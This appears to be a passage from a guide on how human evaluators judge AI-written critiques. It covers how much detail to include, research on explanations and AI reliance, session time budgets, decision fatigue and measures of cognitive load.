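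At the other extreme, the critic could trace the withdrawal through every function that handles it. Each line would be easy to confirm, but there might be 30 of them, and the evaluator could easily misread one or forget which balance it concerned.

### What another step costs

Some invented figures show how these two effects can work against each other. Suppose a critique is correct, and the evaluator accepts it only after marking every step true. If the argument is a single step, the evaluator judges it correctly 60% of the time. If it is split into two easier steps, the evaluator judges each one correctly 85% of the time, and the chance of judging both correctly is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. The table continues the calculation. Its last column covers a mistaken critique with one false step, which the evaluator rejects if they mark any step false.

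| Steps | Chance of judging each step correctly | Chance of accepting a correct critique | Chance of rejecting a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 85% | 72% | 87% |
| 4 | 93% | 75% | 94% |
| 8 | 95% | 66% | 97% |

An evaluator judging a correct critique does best when it is split into four steps, and does worse with eight steps than with two. Going from four steps to eight raises the chance of judging each step correctly from 93% to 95%, which isn't enough to make up for four more chances to go wrong. Splitting every step in two helps only if the chance of judging each new step correctly is higher than the square root of the old chance. The square root of 0.93 is about 0.964, so the evaluator would need to judge each of the eight steps correctly 96.4% of the time to match the result with four. As a rough guide, each round of splitting has to halve the evaluator's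 error rate per step. That rate fell from 40% to 15% and then to 7% in the first two rounds, but only to 5% in the last.

For mistaken critiques, more steps keep helping, because they turn a false claim hidden inside a leap in the argument into a separate statement the evaluator can examine. If 80 of 100 critiques are correct, the overall share of right verdicts is 60%, 75%, 79% and 72% as the number of steps increases, so four steps remain the best choice.

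The peak depends on assumptions that may not hold for real critiques:

- Each step stops getting much easier. If the evaluator judged each of the eight steps correctly 97% of the time, the total would be 78% and eight steps would beat four. But some slips probably remain however simple the steps are. Someone who misreads one line in 50 gets through 30 lines without a slip only about 55% of the time.
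- Mistakes are independent. In practice, an evaluator who understands caches may get every step right, and one who doesn't may get several wrong. In the extreme case, anyone who gets the hardest step right gets them all right. The totals would then be 60%, 85%, 93% and 95%, with no peak.
- A single mistake always leads to the wrong verdict. An evaluator may notice a slip later, when the sums don't come out, or may lose the thread and still guess correctly. If everyone who goes wrong tosses a coin, the totals for a correct critique become 80%, 86%, 87% and 83%, and the number of steps hardly matters.

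So more detail can make verdicts worse even if every added sentence is true and clear. No one can tell from the figures where the peak lies for a particular critique, or whether there is one.

### Evidence on length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy peaks at a particular length. They gave 24 people in professional jobs 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each question came with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and participants judged whether this output was correct. Eight outputs were correct and seven were wrong. The researchers sorted the outputs, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct judgement for each third, with 95% intervals in brackets.

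| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 25% (13 to 42) | 54% (36 to 71) | 31% (17 to 49) |
| Correct output | 72% (53 to 85) | 81% (72 to 88) | 80% (54 to 93) |

When the output was wrong, people did best if it was medium length. With short and long outputs, they did worse than chance because they usually agreed with the mistake.

These results are too uncertain to justify a word limit. The intervals are wide enough that long outputs might do as well as medium ones. With seven wrong outputs split into three groups, each length has little more than two questions, so one easy question could produce most of the peak. The statistical model accounted for differences between questions but apparently not between people, although each person judged 15 outputs. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that, because longer outputs take longer to read, they can't separate the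 effect of length from that of reading time or tiredness.

The planted errors were also unlike the mistakes in a real critique. The researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so each wrong output contradicted itself. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A mistaken critique is more likely to contain a false claim in the middle, such as that withdrawals don't affect the cache, and a conclusion that follows from it. An evaluator won't find that error by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning.

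Even the long outputs were shorter than a typical technical critique. The stale-balance critique, with all its detail open, is already longer than anything these participants read.

*Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on longer texts, from a university course on artificial intelligence where students could ask an AI tutor for programming help. The researchers picked out 1,718 occasions when a student still seemed confused by the tutor's previous answer. They then looked at the tutor's reply, which averaged 442 words, and at what the student wrote next.

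Each additional 100 words in a reply went with 20% lower odds that the student showed signs of understanding and 10% higher odds of further confusion. Students showed signs of understanding after only about 12% of replies, so the drop for a typical reply is about two percentage points. After allowing for length, replies that contained an analogy, a comparison or an example had about twice the odds of apparent understanding. The kind of detail may therefore matter more than the amount, although only 90 replies contained any of these.

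Sharmin and colleagues point out that the link with length may not be causal. A difficult problem tends to get a long answer, and would probably have confused the student whatever the answer's length. The researchers also counted moving on to a new topic as a sign of understanding, but some of those students may have given up. Still, the result suggests that the amounts in the stale-balance critique (100, 80 and 50) should be among the last details to cut.

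### Adding explanations to examples and proofs

In teaching experiments, researchers decide who receives extra explanation, so the results aren't skewed by difficult questions getting longer answers. A 2010 review combined 21 experiments that compared studying worked examples with and without added explanations. The explanations had minimal benefits overall. They helped more with understanding concepts than with learning procedures, and they weren't necessarily better than asking learners to explain the examples to themselves. If the same is true of evaluators, a sentence explaining what a cache is may be more useful than one explaining how to trace a withdrawal through the code.

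Letting learners ask for explanations doesn't fully solve the problem. Renkl (2001) describes a probability lesson in which learners could request a minimal explanation that gave only the principle, then a longer one that applied it to the example. This helped only moderately, and he went on to study what was going wrong in how learners used the explanations.

An annotated proof is perhaps the closest parallel to a critique with all its detail filled in. Lara Alcock, a mathematics lecturer at Loughborough University, made a set of "e-Proofs" for a course in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Each showed a proof on screen with explanations that students could click through. Each explanation greyed out part of the proof, marked the relevant lines with boxes and arrows, and included a short recorded commentary. Students liked the e-Proofs, and the 38 who answered a survey rated them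 25.5 out of 32 on average.

*Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) tested whether such resources help students learn. In the first experiment, 49 students had 15 minutes to study an unfamiliar proof. Of these, 21 used an e-Proof, a multimedia version with added explanation, and 28 read the proof on paper without the explanation. The two groups did about equally well on a comprehension test immediately afterwards. When they took the same test two weeks later, the e-Proof group's average had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 and the paper group's by 1.3.

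To find out why, a second experiment tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read two plain proofs and two e-Proofs. Readers' eyes move in jumps with brief pauses between them, and longer pauses generally go with harder mental work. The pauses averaged 301 milliseconds on plain proofs, 300 on e-Proofs with the commentary playing, and 287 on e-Proofs with the commentary off.

The researchers suggest that having explanations available made the students less self-reliant. That is plausible, but the difference is less than 5%, and a student who has just heard a line explained may have less left to work out. The explanations also did little to redirect attention. Alcock had hoped to point out important ideas that students were missing, but students spent the longest on the same lines in both versions.

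The poorer retention matters little for an evaluator, who only needs to reach a verdict. The lack of any immediate benefit matters more, because the students had a short version of the proof in front of them during the test, much as an evaluator would. If evaluators also think less about a step after someone has explained it, they may be less likely to notice that it's false. Roy and colleagues used only correct proofs, so they couldn't test this. They recommend starting with general self-explanation training, like the training Hodds and colleagues tested, instead of annotating each proof.

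### When the explanation may be wrong

Experiments on AI assistance come closer to verification because some of the AI's explanations support wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system that was right half the time gave them answers. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

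The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' results. The last two combine those results for different shares of correct AI answers, assuming people would trust the system equally in each case.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
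| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, and more confident, whether it was right or wrong. Whether an explanation improves the overall score therefore depends partly on how often the AI is right. The last column uses roughly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the AI criticisms of *Nature* papers, and there an explanation with sources does best. But its advantage comes from people accepting more correct answers, so someone running an evaluation to catch mistaken critiques might prefer the sources alone.

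Some of the detail did help people catch mistakes. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so readers could check the claim on the spot. People got 30.3% of the questions right when the wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. There were only three self-contradictory explanations, though, so the difference may be partly due to the questions.

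Sources helped mainly the people who opened them, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't click, though the clickers may also have been more careful in general. The fact that most people didn't open a source is another reason to print the relevant lines of code beside each step instead of only linking to them.

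Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared evidence and explanations more directly. They tested nine kinds of AI assistance on raters who were checking sentences for accuracy, and focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected from web pages. No other kind of help produced a significant overall improvement.

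The quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but lowered it significantly when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The loss was significant only when raters saw the overall verdict with support for it, such as reasoning or a confidence score. A critique nearly always includes both, because it is an argument that the work is flawed.

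As the raters gained practice, the quotations also stopped making a significant difference on the difficult sentences. In a later round with the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences in that round, the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than no help.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also found that people who got a neutrally worded explanation followed an AI's prediction more often than people who saw the prediction alone, but were no more accurate. The 320 participants predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course, using a table of facts about that person. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The explanation drew on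 the same table, so it gave participants little new to check.

An explanation can also raise confidence alone. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation of it:

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
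|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident in their answers but no better at the puzzles. An evaluator's feeling of having understood a critique is therefore a poor sign that the explanation has helped.

However, the same team got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, and the AI was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. They agreed more often with its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and more often replaced its wrong answers with the right ones (47.5% against 27.5%).

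Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument better than a visual puzzle, where the reader has to translate words into shapes. The LSAT students could also compare each sentence of the explanation with the passage in front of them, which people answering questions about South America couldn't do without opening a source. Each group had only 20 students, there were only four wrong AI answers, and the two tasks used different AI models, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. But a critique of a program or a paper is more like the LSAT task if the evaluator has the work open, so the other experiments don't establish that evaluators are better off without explanations.

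### Three rules for stopping

Word counts can't tell a preparer where to stop. These experiments suggest asking what the evaluator can do with each added sentence, which leads to three rules:

1. Stop dividing a step once the evaluator can check it directly against the work.
2. Leave out a sentence if it doesn't help the evaluator check anything that could change the verdict.
3. Stop explaining once the evaluator can reach the verdict without more help.

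To apply the rule about direct checks, the preparer can write down where the evaluator can look in the work to confirm each step. The evaluator can confirm "The cache refreshes every five seconds" from one line in a settings file, so dividing that step further would gain nothing. "A withdrawal doesn't update the cache" is harder to confirm, because no single line of code shows this. The preparer could add that the program writes to the cache in five places, and list them. The evaluator can then check each one and search the code for a sixth. If the preparer can't name any place to look, the step is either still too large or a guess by the critic.

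The rule about useless sentences does most of the cutting. Here is how it might apply to some possible additions to the stale-balance critique:

| Possible addition | What the evaluator could check with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "The settings file gives the refresh interval as five seconds." | The interval | Keep |
| "The withdrawal routine opens a connection to the database, writes the new balance and closes the connection." | Three actions, of which only the writing matters | Shorten to the writing |
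| "Out-of-date copies are a common source of faults in financial software." | Nothing about this program | Leave out |
| "So, once again, the transfer routine relies on an old balance." | Nothing new | Leave out |
| "The attached test withdraws 80 from an account holding 100, then transfers 50, and the balance ends at minus 30." | The overdraft itself | Keep, near the top |

Defining a term gives the evaluator nothing to check in the program, but a critique for a novice should keep the definition because the novice needs it to check the steps that use the term.

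The test in the last row may let an evaluator reach the verdict without following the argument. Someone who runs it and sees minus 30 has strong evidence of the flaw and needs the explanation mainly to repair it. The evaluator still has to check that the test uses the submitted program with its normal settings, because a critic could have switched off a rule against negative balances to run it. If no test is possible, the evaluator can show that the explanation is sufficient by writing down a verdict and the piece of code that decides it, since the visual puzzles showed that feeling confident isn't enough.

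None of the experiments tested these rules for when to stop explaining a critique. The rule about direct checks has the least support. Sources and quotations helped people who were checking facts, but nobody varied how finely an argument was divided while keeping its content the same. The step figures at the start of this section are invented, and Friedman and colleagues' experiment is too small to provide real ones.

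The evidence is better for leaving out text that doesn't help the evaluator check anything new. The comparison at Google DeepMind favoured quotations alone over quotations with reasoning and verdicts, and the redundancy effect in teaching also supports leaving such text out. The LSAT result limits this rule. Those explanations presumably added few facts to the passage, but they helped students a great deal, perhaps by showing them which parts to compare. A sentence that shows the evaluator where to look should therefore count as supporting a check.

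The expertise reversal effect and the practised raters, who no longer gained from assistance, indirectly support stopping when the evaluator can manage alone. Neither shows how to tell when a particular person has reached that point. Asking for a provisional verdict after the core version, before the evaluator opens any detail, would give the people running the session some evidence. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The benefit may be smaller here because the core version of a critique already gives advice. Comparing the provisional and final verdicts would at least show whether the verdict changed after the added detail and, on critiques with a known answer, whether it changed for the better.

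## Deciding how much to read in one session

Working memory limits how many facts an evaluator can combine at once, so splitting a step into smaller ones can help. The length of the session limits how much they can read and check, so they may need fewer critiques or more time. Their performance may also change during the session through tiredness, boredom or practice, and then a break might help.

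The evidence on combining facts is fairly good, and the time needed can mostly be calculated. The effect of a session on people's judgement is much less certain.

### Whether working memory runs down

Cognitive load theory used to assume that a person's working memory capacity changes only with what they know. In *Extending Cognitive Load Theory to Incorporate Working Memory Resource Depletion*, Chen, Castro-Alonso, Sweller and colleagues proposed that mental effort also temporarily reduces it and that rest restores it. They suggested that this depletion explains the spacing effect, the finding that people learn more from the same amount of study when they take breaks. On this account, someone who studies without a break has less working memory left for the later part.

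Researchers tested the idea on two classes of ten-year-olds in Chengdu, China, who were learning to add fractions. One class studied for 15 minutes and took the tests immediately afterwards. The other studied for five minutes on each of three days and took the tests on the fourth. In the memory test, the children judged whether equations were correct while remembering the first digit of each.

| Average score | 15 minutes at once | Five minutes a day |
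|---|---|---|
| Digits remembered | 47% | 78% |
| Equations judged correctly | 80% | 91% |
| Fractions test | 46% | 75% |

These are very large differences for 15 minutes of work. But the researchers assigned whole classes, which may have differed from the start, and they excluded 31 of the 85 children for writing the digits down. In a second experiment, two classes swapped schedules after a week, which made the comparison fairer. Spaced study again led to better mathematics scores, and the children judged fewer equations correctly after continuous study. But this time they remembered about as many digits either way (roughly 70% after continuous study and 68% after spaced study), so only one of the two memory measures showed depletion.

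Chen, Chan and colleagues (2024) followed up with four experiments on 341 people in *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal on working memory*. With simple material, spacing helped but there was no sign of depletion. With more complex material, both effects appeared, but only in learners who knew little about the subject. The researchers concluded that depletion is only one of several causes of the spacing effect. If they are right, the evaluator most at risk is a novice reading a critique with many interacting facts.

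Even that pattern may not hold. Chan, Chen and Paas (2025), in *The role of mental rehearsal and working memory resource depletion*, found a spacing effect in two more experiments but no depletion in either, although one used complex material. They think gaps help mainly because people mentally rehearse the material. They also suggest that depletion may not occur if learners already have schemas for complex material. That's possible, but a hypothesis that can explain both depletion and its absence is hard to test, just as it is when someone adjusts the count of interacting elements after seeing the results.

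The depletion hypothesis drew on work by the psychologist Brandon Schmeichel, who found in 2007 that people did worse on a memory test after writing a story without the letters *a* and *n*. His study was part of a large literature on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. Attempts to replicate that effect have mostly failed. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a joint test by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs, Schmeichel and others found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Neither effect was statistically significant. The evidence for the restricted writing task is somewhat stronger. In two preregistered experiments with more than 1,000 people in total, Katie Garrison, Adam Finley and Schmeichel (2019) found that it increased errors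 on later attention tasks by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Some kinds of effort may slightly reduce working memory, but there is no good reason to expect a noticeable drop in an evaluator's after a quarter of an hour. These experiments don't show what happens after two hours of checking critiques.

### Decision fatigue in medical work

Research on decision fatigue covers longer periods. The idea is that people who make one demanding decision after another start to choose whatever takes less effort. The best-known example is a study of judges, who granted parole much more often in the morning or after a food break. Critics have argued that the study probably overestimated the effect.

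Medical studies are divided on decision fatigue. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) collected 82 studies and found that 45% of the quantitative tests gave significant evidence of it. They also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) analysed two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at eight in the morning and 8.0% at four in the afternoon, while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Antibiotic prescriptions and spinal X-rays, which the researchers had chosen because earlier work suggested they were sensitive to fatigue, showed no consistent trend. The researchers interpret the changes as signs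 of fatigue. But soldiers who come at eight may be sicker than those who come at four, and a rise or a fall in almost any decision can easily be described as a shift towards the easier choice.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They committed to their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data, which came from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would rely more on their usual rating for that kind of complaint.

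The full dataset contained 231,076 calls, but the main tests used two much smaller parts of it. One part came from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and take calls from the same queue. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average, and those on the afternoon shift for about 36 minutes. Across 9,648 calls, the morning nurses' ratings were only 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The other part consisted of calls taken just before and just after a break, and the small differences between them were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In each of the four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

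The same data would have seemed to show decision fatigue if the researchers had looked only at the time of day. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers around eight in the morning and 21.1% around midnight, probably because different people call at night.

An earlier study of telephone nurses by Allan and colleagues did find an effect. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2023), the odds that a nurse would choose a cautious option rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break, but weren't significantly related to the total number of calls in the shift. At that rate, a nurse who initially chose the cautious option half the time would choose it about 63% of the time after ten calls. The Swedish comparison around breaks, which is the closest test of this result, didn't confirm it.

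The Swedish study is the strongest of these, but it measured whether the nurses' decisions shifted, and a nurse could become less accurate without shifting in either direction. That loss of accuracy would matter to evaluators. The typical call also lasted under seven minutes, and software guided the nurse through it. An evaluator reading a technical critique takes longer and has less guidance.

Andersson and colleagues also describe a theory in which tired people are less willing, rather than less able, to think hard. Gathering information feels like more effort, so they rely more on what they already expect. A tired evaluator who has found most critiques correct would therefore tend to accept new ones by default. Developers in Baum's code-review experiment spent less time on their second large review, which fits lower willingness at least as well as a depleted memory. A shorter session or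 a change of task might help in either case, but better pay or a more interesting critique should help only if the problem is unwillingness.

### Where the advice on review speed comes from

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The usual source is Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), published by SmartBear, which sells code-review software. The book reports on about 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines of code, over ten months at Cisco.

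The dataset is large but observational, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The main measure, defects found per thousand lines, can fall as reviews get larger even if reviewers work equally well. If every review found one defect, a 100-line review would score 10 per thousand and a 500-line review would score 2. Large changes may also contain a lot of routine code with few defects.

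Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM, recommended in 1976 that they last no more than two hours, because teams seemed to find fewer errors after that. He based this on his experience as a manager, not on an experiment.

The evidence for working slowly is stronger. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed data from a training course in which developers reviewed their own programs. Those who reviewed at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code, and speed still mattered after the analysis controlled for ability. Baum's participants reviewed the small change at about 220 lines an hour and the first large one at about 720, and they found a much larger share of the defects in the small one, though the changes also differed in other ways.

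None of this gives a limit in words or critiques. A 90-minute limit is a reasonable starting convention because it is cautious and easy to schedule, but it isn't a measured property of human attention.

### Jurors and technical evidence

Jurors resemble evaluators more than most students do, because they must judge a technical argument that may be wrong. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a trial about whether a chemical had caused a man's illness. The scientist testifying for him had either outstanding or more modest credentials, and explained the evidence in either plain or highly technical language. Jurors were more persuaded by the scientist with outstanding credentials when the testimony was technical, but credentials made little difference when it was plain.

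An evaluator who can't follow a critique may judge it by who or what wrote it. Hiding the critic's name removes one such cue, but a confident style would remain.

The evidence that taking notes helps is less clear. In an experiment by Lynne ForsterLee, Irwin Horowitz and Martin Bourgeois (1994), mock jurors who took notes during a complex civil trial remembered more of the evidence and were better at telling strong claims from weak ones. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) tested note-taking in 160 real trials in 33 American states and found that it did little harm, but they also found little evidence that it improved jurors' memory or decisions. Decisions are hard to assess in real trials, though, because nobody knows which verdict is correct.

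Jurors can't replay the evidence they hear, so notes should matter more to them than to an evaluator who can reread the critique. An evaluator's notes are probably most useful for recording intermediate results and doubts, which the critique doesn't contain. It makes sense to allow a minute or two per critique for taking notes.

### When the volume of criticism grows

AI systems can produce more text than anyone has time to check, and recent studies give some idea of how long checking takes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed actors playing patients and drafted notes with a diagnosis and a plan. Experienced physicians who reviewed the drafts took slightly longer over the AI's notes than over notes by other clinicians, which the researchers think was because the AI's notes were wordier.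 Reviewing still took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

The physicians often shortened the AI's notes, for example by cutting its justification of the diagnosis. Independent raters judged that these edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93% of the 60 cases and made it worse in 22%. The AI's diagnoses were usually good already, which left little to improve, but time spent on a review still doesn't guarantee a better result.

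*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few published timings for evaluating critiques. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics and decision theory, each scored for qualities such as correctness and clarity. Rating a critique took about 5 to 15 minutes when both the critique and the text it addressed were short. One person rated 946 of the critiques, which at ten minutes each would take about 158 hours, or 105 sessions of 90 minutes.

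The scientists who judged criticisms of *Nature* papers took a similar time, just under ten minutes per criticism, including reading the papers. This was possible because each paper came with many criticisms, so they had to learn it only once. Cooper's raters also normally saw all the critiques of one text in a row.

Reading more criticism might be worth the time if it revealed more real flaws. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of producing AI reviews of 271 papers. The first was an existing AI reviewer. The second gave that reviewer about three times as much computing to look for more problems. The third used about as much computing as the second, but checked its existing criticisms against the paper before looking for new ones.

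| | Existing reviewer | More searching | Checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms per review | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Reviews with a major criticism that needed removing or narrowing | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Reviews that missed a major problem | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |

More searching added four criticisms per review but hardly changed how often a review missed something important. Checking first produced the shortest reviews, and about half as many contained an unsupported major criticism. At ten minutes per criticism, an evaluator would need about 3 hours and 40 minutes for the longest reviews and 2 hours and 10 minutes for the shortest. AI models made all these judgements, and they may share blind spots with the reviewers. Still, the result suggests an organiser with too many critiques should have them checked and merged before asking evaluators to read faster.

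### A budget for one session

Suppose an evaluator has four critiques of the same banking program. Each is 300 words long and depends on six facts, like the stale-balance critique with its detail open and some code beside it. A budget might look like this:

| Activity | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Getting to know the program | Once | 10 |
| Reading | 4 critiques × 300 words, at 100 words a minute | 12 |
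| Checking facts against the code | 4 critiques × 6 facts × 2 minutes | 48 |
| Joining the parts and looking for safeguards | 4 critiques × 4 minutes | 16 |
| Recording the verdict and the code that decides it | 4 critiques × 1 minute | 4 |
| Break after two critiques | Once | 10 |
| Total | | 100 |

The session contains 90 minutes of work, and each critique takes 20 minutes. The reading speed is deliberately slow because an evaluator has to stop and reread. Marc Brysbaert (2019) averaged many studies and found that adults read ordinary non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. The other figures are guesses, and organisers should replace them with times from a trial run.

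Reading takes up a small part of the session. Doubling the length of the critiques would add 12 minutes if they depended on the same facts, while doubling the number of facts they depend on would add 48 minutes at the same length.

The budget also depends on the estimated time to check each fact. If each fact takes three minutes instead of two, the work grows from 90 minutes to 114. Dropping one critique brings it back to 88, so the right number for that evaluator is three. It is better to learn this from a trial run than to have the evaluator rush the last critique. A simple rule is to start a critique only if there is enough time left to finish it.

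If several evaluators judge the same critiques, each should get them in a different random order. This spreads any effect of tiredness or practice across all the critiques instead of concentrating it on whichever one the organiser put last.

### Breaks, rotation and caps

The break in the budget is based more on common sense than on evidence. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that people who oversee AI systems take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and split long jobs into shifts with other people. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output and giving overseers a break when they miss one. They argue for these measures but don't test them.

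A ten-minute break takes up a tenth of the session above, which is little time to give up if the break helps even slightly. The benefit of rotating between programs is harder to judge. In an experiment described by Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, people who had been ignoring words did worse on a later memory test with words but not on one with arrows, which suggests that a change of material might work as a partial rest. But getting to know a different program takes ten minutes in this budget, so it makes sense to change programs only at the break, and only after finishing the first one.

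Organisers also need a limit on how many critiques they accept. Naito (2026) proposes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs should never exceed the reviewers' available time. Forty critiques at 20 minutes each need 800 minutes. Five evaluators with 80 minutes each have 400, so 20 critiques have to wait or go to someone else. If the organiser sends all 40 anyway, each critique gets ten minutes. If every critique needs two independent verdicts, the same five people can handle only ten critiques.

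Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and no one knows whether quality falls sharply at the limit or gradually before it. As some evidence of what happens when time runs short, he cites a study of American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Evaluators short of time might likewise accept more critiques, including mistaken ones.

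### Carrying a critique over to a second sitting

Some critiques won't fit into one session. One with 40 facts would take 80 minutes to check at two minutes each, before any time for reading or for joining the parts. Others will turn out to be harder than the budget allowed. It makes sense to carry a critique over in these situations:

- The remaining parts need more time than the session has left.
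- The evaluator has reread the same step several times without being able to say what it claims.
- The verdict depends on something that isn't available yet, such as a test result or a missing file.

The best place to stop is at the end of a part, such as part B of the stale-balance critique. An evaluator who stopped in the middle of part C would have to work out the two balances again.

People forget a lot between sessions, though how much depends on the material. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and found that relearning them a day later took only about a third less effort. People remember meaningful arguments longer, and the students who read a proof on paper in Roy's experiment did only slightly worse after two weeks. But they had a short version of the proof to look at, and an evaluator may need details that a general understanding leaves out.

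If Oberauer's results with word lists apply here, an evaluator may come back remembering that "the cache" refreshes every five seconds but not which of two caches they checked. A short note before stopping should therefore include:

- each result accepted so far, with its conditions and the lines of code that support it
- the exact names of anything easily confused, such as the two caches
- doubts that are still open, for example "haven't looked for a rule against negative balances"
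- the next thing to check.

Writing the note takes perhaps three minutes, and rereading it with the critique and the relevant code takes another seven. Splitting a 120-minute critique into two sittings therefore raises the total to about 130 minutes. The extra time is worthwhile if the evaluator would otherwise rush the last half hour, but splitting a 20-minute critique would increase the total time by half.

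The joining step should always take place in the second sitting, with the earlier results in view.

The spacing effect concerns how much people remember later, so it isn't a reason to split critiques that would fit into one session. It's more relevant to preparation. Someone who will judge the same kind of flaw for several weeks may learn more from two short sets of worked examples on different days than from one long set.

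## Noticing overload and deciding what to do with the verdict

An evaluator can finish a session on time without absorbing the critique. This is hard to see from outside, because the evaluator gives a verdict either way. Psychologists measure cognitive load in three main ways, and each detects something different.

### Ratings, second tasks and pupils

| Measure | What the person does | What it detects | Main weakness |
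|---|---|---|---|
| Effort rating | Marks a scale from very low to very high mental effort | How hard the work felt | Doesn't show why it felt hard |
| Secondary task | Presses a key whenever the screen changes colour, for example | Moments when the main task leaves little attention to spare | Disturbs the main task |
| Physiological signs | Wears a sensor or sits in front of an eye tracker | Changes in pupil size, heart rate or brain activity | Other things cause the same changes |

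Self-ratings of mental effort are the easiest measure to collect and the most common. The best-known scale has one question and nine points, but de Jong found that researchers have freely changed the wording and the number of points. Some versions measure difficulty instead of effort, which can give the opposite result. For example, an evaluator who gave up on a critique could truthfully report great difficulty and little effort.

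The ratings also have no fixed meaning. In one study that de Jong describes, the most successful group rated its load at about 43% of the scale, while in another the least successful group rated it at 36%. Nobody knows what rating marks the start of overload, so two groups may both be overloaded even if one reports less load than the other. A rating of 7 out of 9 therefore means little by itself, but a jump from an evaluator's usual 4 to a 7 is a good reason for the organiser to ask what happened.

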